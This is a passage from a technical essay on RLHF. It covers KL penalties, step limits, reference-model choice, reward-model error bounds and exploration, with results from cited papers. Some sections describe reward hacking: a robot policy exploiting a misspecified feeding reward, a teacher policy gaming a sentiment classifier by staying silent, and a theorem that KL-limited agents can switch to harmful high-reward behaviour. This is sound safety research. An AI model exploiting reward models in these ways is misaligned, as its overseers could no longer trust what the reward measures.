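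If $y$ scores half a point higher and $\eta=1$, the target is to multiply its odds by 1.65. The method doesn't use clipping. Gao, Chang and colleagues object that clipping cannot guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one, since it only removes the incentive to push further on sampled responses whose probabilities have already moved too far.

In their summarisation experiments they also subtracted $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, with $\beta=0.05$. An exact update then becomes

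$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta}\; e^{\eta r}$$

The policy settles at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ for any reasonably small $\eta$. At $\eta=1$, each iteration closes 5% of the remaining gap in log odds. A training method might use both parameters because $\beta$ determines the final policy and $\eta$ determines how quickly training reaches it.

Real training runs stop before they converge. Gao, Chang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with different values of $\eta$ and the same $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human-written ones.

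| Step size η | KL from initial model (nats) | Reward model score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 1.37 | 55.5% |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 1.60 | 59.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 2.44 | 70.2% |
| 2.0 | 16.9 | 1.76 | 62.5% |

$\beta$ alone does not determine the final distance, since the KL column varies while $\beta$ is fixed. Doubling the step size $\eta$ from 1 to 2 shortened the distance, so the step size is an unreliable way to control it. PPO with the same reference penalty reached a win rate of 67.4% at 27.2 nats, not far from REBEL's best.

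### How small steps add up

For small moves, KL divergence is roughly quadratic. If an update changes the policy's parameters by $\Delta$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. The square root of KL therefore behaves like a length. A step of 0.001 nats has length 0.032. If 100 such steps all point the same way, their lengths add up to 3.2, and the total is $3.2^2$, or about 10 nats. If the steps are unrelated, their squares add instead, and the total is about 0.1 nats. In general, $n$ steps of $\epsilon$ nats each cover about $n^2\epsilon$ when they line up and $n\epsilon$ when they don't.

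The approximation needn't hold at 10 nats, but the quadratic law is sometimes exact. For example, under mirror descent with a fixed reward that is Gaussian under the reference model, the total KL after $T$ steps is $T^2$ times the KL of the first step. A fixed reward model pushes the policy in a fairly steady direction, and the roughly quadratic growth of KL in unpenalised PPO runs suggests that the steps in practice are closer to aligned than to random.

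Tightening the limit doesn't change this much, because cutting the allowance per step to a quarter only doubles the number of aligned steps needed to reach a given distance. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* found that helpfulness fell consistently across models once further fine-tuning had moved them about 0.3 nats per token from their starting points. With aligned steps of 0.001 nats per token, a model would reach that distance in 18 updates.

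### What closeness to the previous policy averages out

Staying near the previous policy can also reduce the effect of errors over many updates. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) studied reinforcement learning in which each iteration makes a new estimate of how much reward will follow each action. They showed that a KL penalty towards the previous policy makes the algorithm act on an average of all its past estimates. Errors then tend to cancel rather than accumulate, and the bound on the resulting loss grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

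The two terms' effects separate neatly. Let $q_t$ be the estimates at iteration $t$, and add an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ to the mirror-descent objective. Starting from a uniform policy and applying the update repeatedly gives

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \exp\Big(\eta\kappa \sum_{j=0}^{t} \kappa^{\,j}\, q_{t-j}\Big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{1+\eta\alpha}$$

Without entropy, $\kappa=1$, and every past estimate counts equally. The sum keeps growing, so the policy eventually concentrates on the action that looks best. Staying close to the previous policy only slows this loss of variety. With entropy, old estimates fade, and the weights in the exponent approach a total of $1/\alpha$. Entropy therefore determines how spread out the final policy is, while $\eta$ and $\alpha$ together determine how many estimates it averages. At $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the policy averages away as much independent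 noise as a plain mean of 21 estimates would. However, *StaQ* (2025), a later analysis of a similar scheme, finds that a heavier KL term, which increases the averaging, can slow convergence.

Vieillard and colleagues note that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks, and they supplement the theory with extensive experiments. A more basic limitation for RLHF is that averaging only removes noise that differs from one iteration to the next, such as random variation in which responses a batch contains. A frozen reward model that overrates lists does so at every iteration, so averaging doesn't remove that error.

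### Trust regions for language models

Recent work has mostly tried to replace clipping with a better step limit. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces an exact KL limit at every token. When an update exceeds the limit, the method replaces the new distribution with the closest one that satisfies it, which is a weighted geometric average of the old and new distributions. Unlike clipping, this keeps a learning signal for tokens at the limit. Computing this over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take too much memory, so the method uses only the few tokens, usually five to ten, that hold 99.999% of the probability.

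The experiments trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with automatic checkers supplying the reward. The table shows the share of problems solved by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when trained with each of five algorithms, which differ mainly in how they estimate advantages.

| Algorithm | Held-out problems: clipping | Held-out problems: TROLL | Other mathematics tests: clipping | Other mathematics tests: TROLL |
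|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr.GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 58.0% |

GSPO with clipping diverged during training. For GRPO and Dr.GRPO, the gains nearly vanished on the other tests. On programming tasks, TROLL solved 7 to 18 percentage points more problems than clipping. It also kept entropy higher, so a better step limit may help exploration, at least for a while. A tighter limit slowed training but led to the same final success rate, while a looser one lowered it. These results are consistent with the limit controlling the pace of training. Becker and colleagues state that TROLL does not hold the policy near a fixed reference.

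Qi and colleagues keep PPO's structure but block updates based on how much probability has moved instead of the ratio. To test whether tiny learning rates make a limit redundant, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, while theirs came close to 100%. At most 0.5% of the updates caused the collapse. These updates followed a bad response and lowered the probability of one of its tokens by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates was enough to stabilise training.

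Qi and colleagues also showed that it matters which probabilities represent the previous policy. Training systems often generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. The limit worked when they measured it from the probabilities of the program that generated the responses, but training collapsed when they used the other program's recomputed values. This fits the purpose of a step limit, which is to keep the policy close to the one that generated its data.

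### Can a step limit replace the reference penalty?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton remarked that PPO's implicit pull towards a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why. But their PPO runs without a KL penalty towards the reference policy still overoptimized, even though they had this pull.

A step limit bounds the total if the number of steps is also fixed. To keep a run of 1,000 updates within about 10 nats even if every update moves the policy in the same direction, each update must stay within 0.00001 nats. This amounts to early stopping, and since the reference penalty itself acted like early stopping in those experiments, a developer might lose nothing by replacing the penalty with a step limit. This may also explain why a lower learning rate made training more stable at two of the three model sizes Çağatan and Akgün tested.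 With aligned steps, a tenfold smaller rate cuts the KL distance a hundredfold over the same number of updates. However, "well-tuned" then means tuned to the length of the run and to the reward model's peak, so a developer who trains for longer has to tune again.

With learned reward models, the direct evidence comes only from short runs. Gao, Chang and colleagues dropped the reference penalty when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the UltraFeedback prompts. After one iteration over the whole set, its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, rose from 22.3 to 34.5. After the third iteration, the score had fallen to 30.0, although the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, held at about 50%. They suspect overfitting to the prompts. The step penalty in the first iteration was only a millionth of a point per nat, so the learning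 rate and the length of the run must have been the main limits on how far the model moved. The result is therefore evidence that one pass can succeed without a reference penalty, but it provides little evidence about step limits.

Qi and colleagues also used their method to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a learned reward model. The learned reward rose faster and higher than with GRPO, which a better optimiser should achieve whether or not the reward is accurate. The Qwen model's length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 is more reassuring, but it measures only the finished model, so it can't show when further training would start to do harm.

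The longer runs without a reference term use automatic checkers, which remove the reward model's errors but don't prevent drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that such training sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can move from its starting point, because the wording of its reasoning can change freely as long as the answers stay correct.

Gao, Chang and colleagues also cite the reverse claim, that a penalty towards the initial model makes clipping unnecessary. The two-answer example shows that this can't hold in general, since a policy can make a large jump without moving further from the reference model. The claim may well hold when something else keeps updates small.

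*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that removing the reference penalty is often unwise, because the space of possible texts is vast and rewards are sparse, but acknowledges that the penalty also slows progress. The same problem arises in image generation. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), each update starts from a model that itself keeps changing, and the resulting drift leads to reward exploitation. The paper therefore adds a KL penalty towards the fixed initial model. This penalty is weak on low-reward samples, so that they can change quickly, and strong on high-reward samples, where exploits would appear.

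## Which reference model to stay near

A penalty towards the reference model keeps the reward model reliable only if the reference model's responses resemble the ones that people compared. This assumption is explicit in the chi-squared bound on reward model error, which starts from the error on the reference model's own responses. The KL penalty needs the same assumption, but it compares the policy only with the reference model, so training doesn't measure how far the reference model's responses are from the ones people compared.

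### The reference model and the comparisons

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in the reward model's training data. The policy's distance from those data splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right]$$

The penalty controls only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The other term is zero when the reference model's responses match those in the comparisons. Otherwise, training can raise it by favouring responses that the reference model gives but the comparisons lack.

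Reusing comparisons from an older checkpoint can easily create a mismatch between the reference model and the reward model's training data. Suppose the new reference model always reasons step by step, the older model did so in one answer out of 1,000, and the two are otherwise alike. Before training begins, the policy's measured KL divergence from the new reference model is zero, but its divergence from the older model, whose answers the reward model was trained on, is already 6.9 nats.

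Fortunately, the comparisons need not come entirely from the reference model. If it wrote a share $c$ of them, then $\mu$ is at least $c$ times $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every response, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log\frac{1}{c}$$

If the reference model wrote a quarter of the responses in the comparison data, the policy is at most 1.4 nats further from the data than from the reference model, and the chi-squared bound on the average error at most doubles. If it wrote 1%, the limits are 4.6 nats and a factor of ten. Stiennon and colleagues mixed responses from several sources but included the initial policy, so staying near that policy was fairly safe. A developer whose comparisons contain only responses from other companies' models has no such guarantee.

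### Reward shift and KL estimation

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate this problem from errors in estimating the penalty itself. They consider a developer who draws $n$ prompts, samples $K$ responses to each, and averages the reward model's scores minus $\beta$ times the log ratio $\ell$. To stop a few extreme responses from swamping the average, the code clips each log ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The question is how far this average can be from the objective with the true reward and the exact KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

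$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}}_{\text{reward shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\big]}_{\text{KL clipping}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root mean squared error on its training distribution, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence of the policy's prompts and responses from that distribution.

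Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with four responses each, $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=10$ and 95% confidence. The sampling term is then 0.14. With a reward model error of 0.1 and a chi-squared divergence of 3, reward shift adds 0.2. If 1% of responses have a log ratio of 30 nats, clipping adds 0.01. Using 100 times as many prompts would cut the sampling term to 0.014 and leave the other two unchanged. More careful estimation of the KL penalty therefore can't make up for reward model error when the policy has moved far from the reward model's training data.

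A low clipping threshold reduces sampling noise but distorts the penalty. Tang and colleagues recommend clipping a share of responses that shrinks as the sample grows, about 14% in this example. Clipping also weakens the penalty on the responses that should be penalized most. At $\tau=10$ the deduction stops at 0.5 points, so a response with a log ratio of 40 nats loses no more than one with 10.

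They also split the coverage factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ into a part for responses and a part for prompts. If one in ten comparisons is about programming but half of the RL training prompts are, the prompt part is 1.7. If only one in a hundred is, it is 5. The KL penalty compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure this shift. Even if the policy were identical to the reference model, its responses would be scored by a reward model trained on few programming comparisons.

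Within a prompt, though, the analysis uses one symbol, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for both the model in the penalty and the source of the comparisons. Tang and colleagues allow that source to be a mixture of models, but their split then measures the policy's distance from the whole mixture, while the usual penalty measures its distance from a single fine-tuned model. The bound also depends on $\varepsilon$, which they note typically can't be observed from pairwise labels. The bound is more useful for showing which errors more sampling can remove than for certifying a particular run.

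### The price of a rare response

Even with well-matched data, the KL penalty can discourage responses that the reward model judges reliably. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability $p$ has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the reference model. For a probability of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats, which subtracts 0.69 points of reward at $\beta=0.05$, whether the reward model learned from thousands of similar responses or from none. If the reference model wrote the responses being compared, a large penalty seems reasonable, because a sample of 200,000 responses would probably not contain one that rare. But if a stronger model wrote them and often gives such responses, the penalty steers the policy away from text that the reward model judges accurately.

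Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past actions, has the same difficulty. BEAR, an algorithm that Kumar and colleagues published in 2019, requires the policy only to stay within the log's support, not to match its action frequencies. In principle, the policy may choose freely among actions whose probability under the logged behaviour is at least some threshold. If the log contains 100 actions equally often and one of them is best, always choosing that action produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats but satisfies the support constraint.

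Such a threshold is hard to set for language. An ordinary 200-token answer, at one nat per token, has a probability of $e^{-200}$ under the reference model, so any threshold low enough to allow it also allows a lot of short nonsense. The threshold would have to apply to kinds of response rather than exact strings. An uncertainty penalty does roughly this through the reward model's features.

A policy that always gives this answer has a KL divergence of 200 nats from the reference model, all of it from lost entropy, since the answer is as probable as the reference model's typical answers. A support constraint would not penalize this policy. It could keep responses where the reward model is reliable, but it would not help exploration, so a developer who used one would need a separate entropy term.

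### Measuring distance from the data directly

If the reward model's data matter, the obvious remedy is to penalise distance from them instead of from a reference model. Tien, He and colleagues tried this on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

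| Task | Reward model accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding task is a clear example of a policy moving outside the reward model's training data. Nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance to the mouth instead of a smaller absolute one. The policy then moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, where the signed distance is negative.

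Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the reward model's data from the policy's behaviour, converted its output into an estimate of KL divergence, and subtracted that estimate, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. They tried four weights from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and the results got worse. They had frozen the classifier before training the policy, and they think the policy exploited the classifier's errors as well as the reward model's.

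This result is evidence against using a frozen, learned estimate of the distance, not against penalising the distance itself. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a trained classifier and got good results, but theirs compared the base policy with the current one, so they had to keep training it as the policy changed. Using a language model as the reference also avoids the problem, because it gives an exact probability for every response.

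A developer can also fit the reference model to the comparisons. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) did this for its Pythia models by fine-tuning each one on the preferred responses in the dataset. That should bring the reference model closer to the reward model's data, but fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the wrong direction because it can stay small when the model gives responses that the data lack. Suppose the model matches the data except that once in 1,000 times it gives a response the data never contain. The forward divergence is only 0.001 nats, but a policy that always gives that response is 6.9 nats from the reference model and infinitely far from the data.

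### When the reference model only imitates

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the gap between people and a model that predicts them undermines the KL penalty as a safety measure. A developer may trust people not to behave in a certain way, but the penalty only keeps the policy near the model. Where the model has no evidence about what people would do, it must spread its probability over many possibilities, and the policy can exploit any of them.

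Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that averages over every computable explanation of the data, giving each a prior weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the program that expresses it. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, and any event that has not yet happened, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so only the prior separates them. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the predictor still gives the switched behaviour a weight of about $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that switches therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about $\Delta\ln 2$ nats over its whole lifetime, or 0.69 nats per extra bit.

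More data helps surprisingly little. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but how much this matters depends on how short the programs are. The paper describes the fixed part as small because it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even a total length of 1,000 bits equals 693 nats, far more than RLHF usually allows for one response. The result therefore has little relevance to a chatbot that starts afresh with each short conversation, and more to an agent with one long history and an allowance that grows with every action. The argument also depends on near-maximal reward being harmful and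 on the policy being capable enough to find the behaviour that earns it. The paper acknowledges, too, that no language model is an ideal predictor.

Their experiment tests a weaker claim, that a policy can redirect a real language model into simple, undesirable behaviour with little KL divergence. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference model. An automatic classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the reward. Instead of penalising KL divergence, they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget over a 256-token episode.

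With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the reference model predicted more silence too, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy used nearly all of its allowed divergence on the same strategy and partly succeeded. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

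In longer episodes with the same total KL budget, the average KL per token fell, but empty replies were at least as frequent. A per-token KL target can therefore look strict while still allowing a permanent change in behaviour, so Cohen and colleagues advise thinking in terms of total KL.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people would never write the silent teacher. A KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a reference probability of roughly one in 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, but they did not check any data. Web text includes plenty of badly formatted transcripts, so Mixtral may have learned the blank lines from its data rather than invented them. The KL limit permitted a poor policy in either case, but the result supports their theory only if Mixtral invented the blank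 lines. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its policy had earned too little reward.

They propose a pessimistic reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of a set of plausible imitators gives it. If one imitator gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives them 60% and 40%, the minimums are 60% and 10%. The remaining 30% becomes the probability of asking a person for help. As long as the set includes a correct model of the trusted people, a policy is never closer to this reference than to the people, so limiting its divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from the people. Nobody knows how to compute this reference for language models, and the researchers are reluctant to endorse an ensemble as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

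### Stronger reference models in DPO

The reference model is usually the model that training starts from, but DPO allows any model that can assign probabilities to the responses. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the comparisons in UltraFeedback. They tried each model's own starting point as the reference, then two stronger models. The scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, at the best $\beta$ for each pairing.

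| Model trained | Before DPO | Own starting point as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 (β = 0.01) | 20.3 (β = 1) | 15.4 (β = 0.01) |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 (β = 0.02) | 7.9 (β = 1) | 11.2 (β = 1) |

The two reference models scored 20.6 and 34.4 on their own, so the stronger one was not the better choice for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference model must resemble the model being trained. Mistral 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct share a base model, while Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2.

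The best values of $\beta$ suggest how the stronger reference helped. DPO fits the policy's log odds between two responses to the reference model's log odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If people prefer one response by 80 to 20, the reward term is 139 nats at $\beta=0.01$ but only 1.4 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=1$, training therefore mostly teaches the policy to copy the reference model's relative probabilities. Mistral's final score of 20.3, just below its reference's 20.6, is consistent with this. The improvement probably came from imitating a better model, and the experiment doesn't show that the stronger reference kept the policy where the comparisons were more informative.

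Using the starting model as the reference was safe only within a narrow range of $\beta$. Tulu 2 scored 10.5 at $\beta=0.02$, fell below its starting score at 0.01, and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Mistral did worse without a reference model, scoring 12.8 at best and writing answers about twice as long. With a reference that ignored the prompt, and so measured only how likely the text was in general, the score reached 13.6.

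### References that move with the policy

One can also update the reference model as the policy changes, instead of choosing a better fixed one. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this during DPO, either by blending a share of the policy's weights into the reference after every step or by replacing the reference with the current policy at intervals. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback prompts, using a share of 0.8 for blending and an interval of 32 steps for replacement.

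| Starting model and test | Fixed reference | Blended every step | Replaced every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base model, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct model, Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

The two starting models also differed in the source of their comparisons. The Instruct model was trained on its own responses, with a separate ranking model selecting the best and worst of eight. The base model was trained on UltraFeedback's existing responses, which predate Llama 3. The moving reference helped the base model much more, as one would expect if a fixed reference works poorly when the responses come from other models. But the base model also had more room to improve, and with KTO, another method related to DPO, the gains on AlpacaEval were larger for the Instruct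 model. The fixed-reference scores come from an earlier study whose set-up the team copied.

Results on the Pythia models were mixed. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote summaries, replacing the reference every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO in 49% of comparisons and lost in 41%, with the rest tied. Blending won only 40% and lost 48%. With 12 billion parameters, both versions lost to ordinary DPO by a small margin.

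Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted GPT-4's judgments of quality against KL divergence from the starting model. Fixed and moving references gave similar quality at small distances, but at larger distances quality was higher with the moving reference and began to decline later. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty only moved the policy along one fixed curve. Here the curve changed, so distance from the starting model can't fully explain the decline. Gorbatovski's team attributes the change to DPO's loss, which flattens as the policy moves away from its reference, making it hard to reverse an early fall in the probability of good responses. Updating the reference restores the slope. However, this fixes a problem in DPO's training dynamics, and the policy in these experiments never searched for errors in a learned reward model.

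A larger blending share makes the reference a weaker anchor. If the policy moves steadily, a reference that blends in a share $s$ of the policy's weights at each step trails it by $(1-s)/s$ steps. At $s=0.8$ that is a quarter of a step, so the reference is practically the current policy and only limits the size of each step. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) uses a much slower average, with $s=0.01$, which trails by 99 steps. If the policy takes 1,000 steps of 0.00001 nats in the same direction, it ends up about 10 nats from its starting point but only about 0.1 nats from this average, because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved.

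Ramé and colleagues regard this loosening as a benefit, because the policy starts close to the fine-tuned model and gains freedom as training continues. Besides using the moving average, they merge several separately trained policies and then move the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting model, which restores some of the lost closeness. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a moving average as the anchor, alongside an update that already pulls the policy towards a reward-weighted version of the policy that generated the samples.

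The KL penalty can also be split between two reference models. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a share $\omega$ of it to the initial model $\pi_0$ and the rest to the current policy. This is equivalent to a single penalty towards a geometric blend of the two, and the exact update has the same form as REBEL's with a reference penalty.

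On a helpfulness task, PPO with the double penalty beat the initial model in 88% of comparisons, while standard PPO beat it in 81%. The double-penalty version also beat standard PPO in 59% of comparisons. With PPO's usual clipping added, it beat the initial model in 90% and standard PPO in 60%. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model judged the replies to 1,000 test prompts.

For any positive $\omega$, a response with zero probability under $\pi_0$ keeps zero probability, so the blend can't literally let the policy explore beyond the initial model's support, although He and colleagues say it does. If the reward stays fixed and the updates are exact, the policy settles, as REBEL's does, at the optimum for an ordinary penalty. The weight of that penalty here is $\omega\beta$, which is 0.05 when $\omega=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$. The double penalty therefore gives steadier steps towards a policy that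 a weaker ordinary penalty would also allow, without changing which model the final policy stays near.

### Resets and retraining

The drawbacks of a fixed reference are more obvious in long training runs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes runs with automatic checkers that stalled after a few hundred steps as the accumulated KL penalty came to dominate the objective. ProRL, a 2025 method, addresses this by periodically replacing the reference model with a copy of the current policy.

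NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) follows the same approach with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model over eight successive runs. The team kept a tiny penalty ($\beta=0.0001$) because it helped to sustain entropy. Validation scores fell towards the end of the first run, then rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. Over all eight runs, the model gained 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

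Each reset also restarted the optimiser, and later runs changed the data, the reward or the length limit, so it is hard to tell how much the new reference contributed. At that weight, the penalty for 100 nats is only 0.01 points, so other explanations, such as the restarted optimiser, are at least plausible.

Resetting the reference model would weaken the protection the penalty gives a learned reward model, but the rewards in these runs came from checkers, so there was no such protection to lose. Copying the policy into the reference model sets $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to zero without moving the policy any closer to the comparisons used to train the reward model. All of that distance is now between the reference model and the comparisons, where the penalty doesn't control it. If each run converged against the same reward model, eight runs at $\beta=0.05$ with resets between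 them would end at the optimum for a single run at $\beta=0.00625$ with the original reference model.

Resetting the reference model to a recent snapshot can also make a loss of variety harder to reverse, because the penalty preserves only the variety that the snapshot still has. If the policy gives one answer 99% of the time when the reference is reset, the penalty then resists a return to the earlier, more varied answers.

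A moving reference is therefore safest when the reward model is retrained on comparisons that include responses from each new reference model. If a tenth of the responses in those comparisons come from the new reference, a policy initialized from it starts at most 2.3 nats from the data, however far it is from the original model. Without new comparisons, each reset allows more improvement only by letting the policy move further into responses that nobody has judged.

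## Exploring to improve the reward model

When people will judge a policy's new responses, uncertainty about a response can be a reason to try it. RLHF papers call this exploration, but they also use the word for two other activities.

### Three meanings of exploration

Exploration can mean search, variety, or learning. In search, the policy has to find responses that a fixed reward model scores highly. Variety means that the finished policy gives a range of responses. In learning, the policy tries responses so that people can judge how good they are.

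Entropy helps with search by keeping attempts varied, but it doesn't direct them toward likely high scores. It also helps with variety, although some of the extra entropy goes to errors and trivial differences. It helps the reward model learn only by chance. For example, a policy that chooses evenly among ten wordings of one answer has an entropy of 2.3 nats, but comparing two of the wordings teaches the reward model almost nothing. A policy that chooses evenly between two different answers has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, yet comparing them can show which answer people prefer.

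*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a model had to say whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. When people choose between the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", their choice shows at most which phrasing they prefer, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which answer they consider right.

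The KL penalty's cross-entropy term works against learning, because it discourages the rare responses for which the reward model usually has the fewest labels.

### Avoiding uncertainty or seeking it

Let $\mu$ be the reward model's estimate for a response and $\sigma$ its uncertainty. An optimistic rule ranks responses by

$$\mu(x,y) + c\,\sigma(x,y)$$

with a positive $c$. The uncertainty penalties described earlier do the opposite and subtract. Consider two candidate responses, with $c=1$.

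| Response | μ | σ | μ − σ | μ + σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

If no more labels are coming, the policy should give A, which has the higher expected reward and the smaller risk of an inflated score. An optimistic bonus would make the policy give B, and the policy would keep giving B because no new label would reduce the uncertainty about B's reward.

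If people will label the responses, trying B loses 0.2 points on average, but only once. If B's true reward is Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation in the table, it has a 37% chance of exceeding 1.0. Learning B's true reward exactly would then add 0.15 points on average each time the same choice comes up again, because the policy can switch to B if B is better and otherwise keep giving A. By the second later use, the total expected gain exceeds the initial loss. If the labels instead lower B's mean to 0.1 and its uncertainty to 0.2, its optimistic score falls to 0.3, and the rule chooses A again.

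The right sign for the uncertainty term therefore depends on whether new labels will be collected. In both cases, $\sigma$ should measure uncertainty due to limited data, not disagreement among raters, because a bonus for disagreement would persist however many labels are collected.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Many online methods draw two responses from the current policy, have someone label them, update the policy and repeat. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because it leaves learning to chance, and proves that it can fail. In the paper's example there are two possible responses, and the reference model almost never gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least an eighth of a point below the optimum for the first $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ comparisons, which is about 6 at $\beta=0.05$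 but about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. A small $\beta$ would let the policy adopt the better response once the labels favoured it, but it does not help the policy produce that response before then.

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, it draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference model. After people label the pair, the policy minimises

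$$\text{DPO loss}(\pi)+c\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)$$

The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model gave. To see why this is optimistic, solve the formula for the optimal policy for $r$ and average over the reference model's responses:

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

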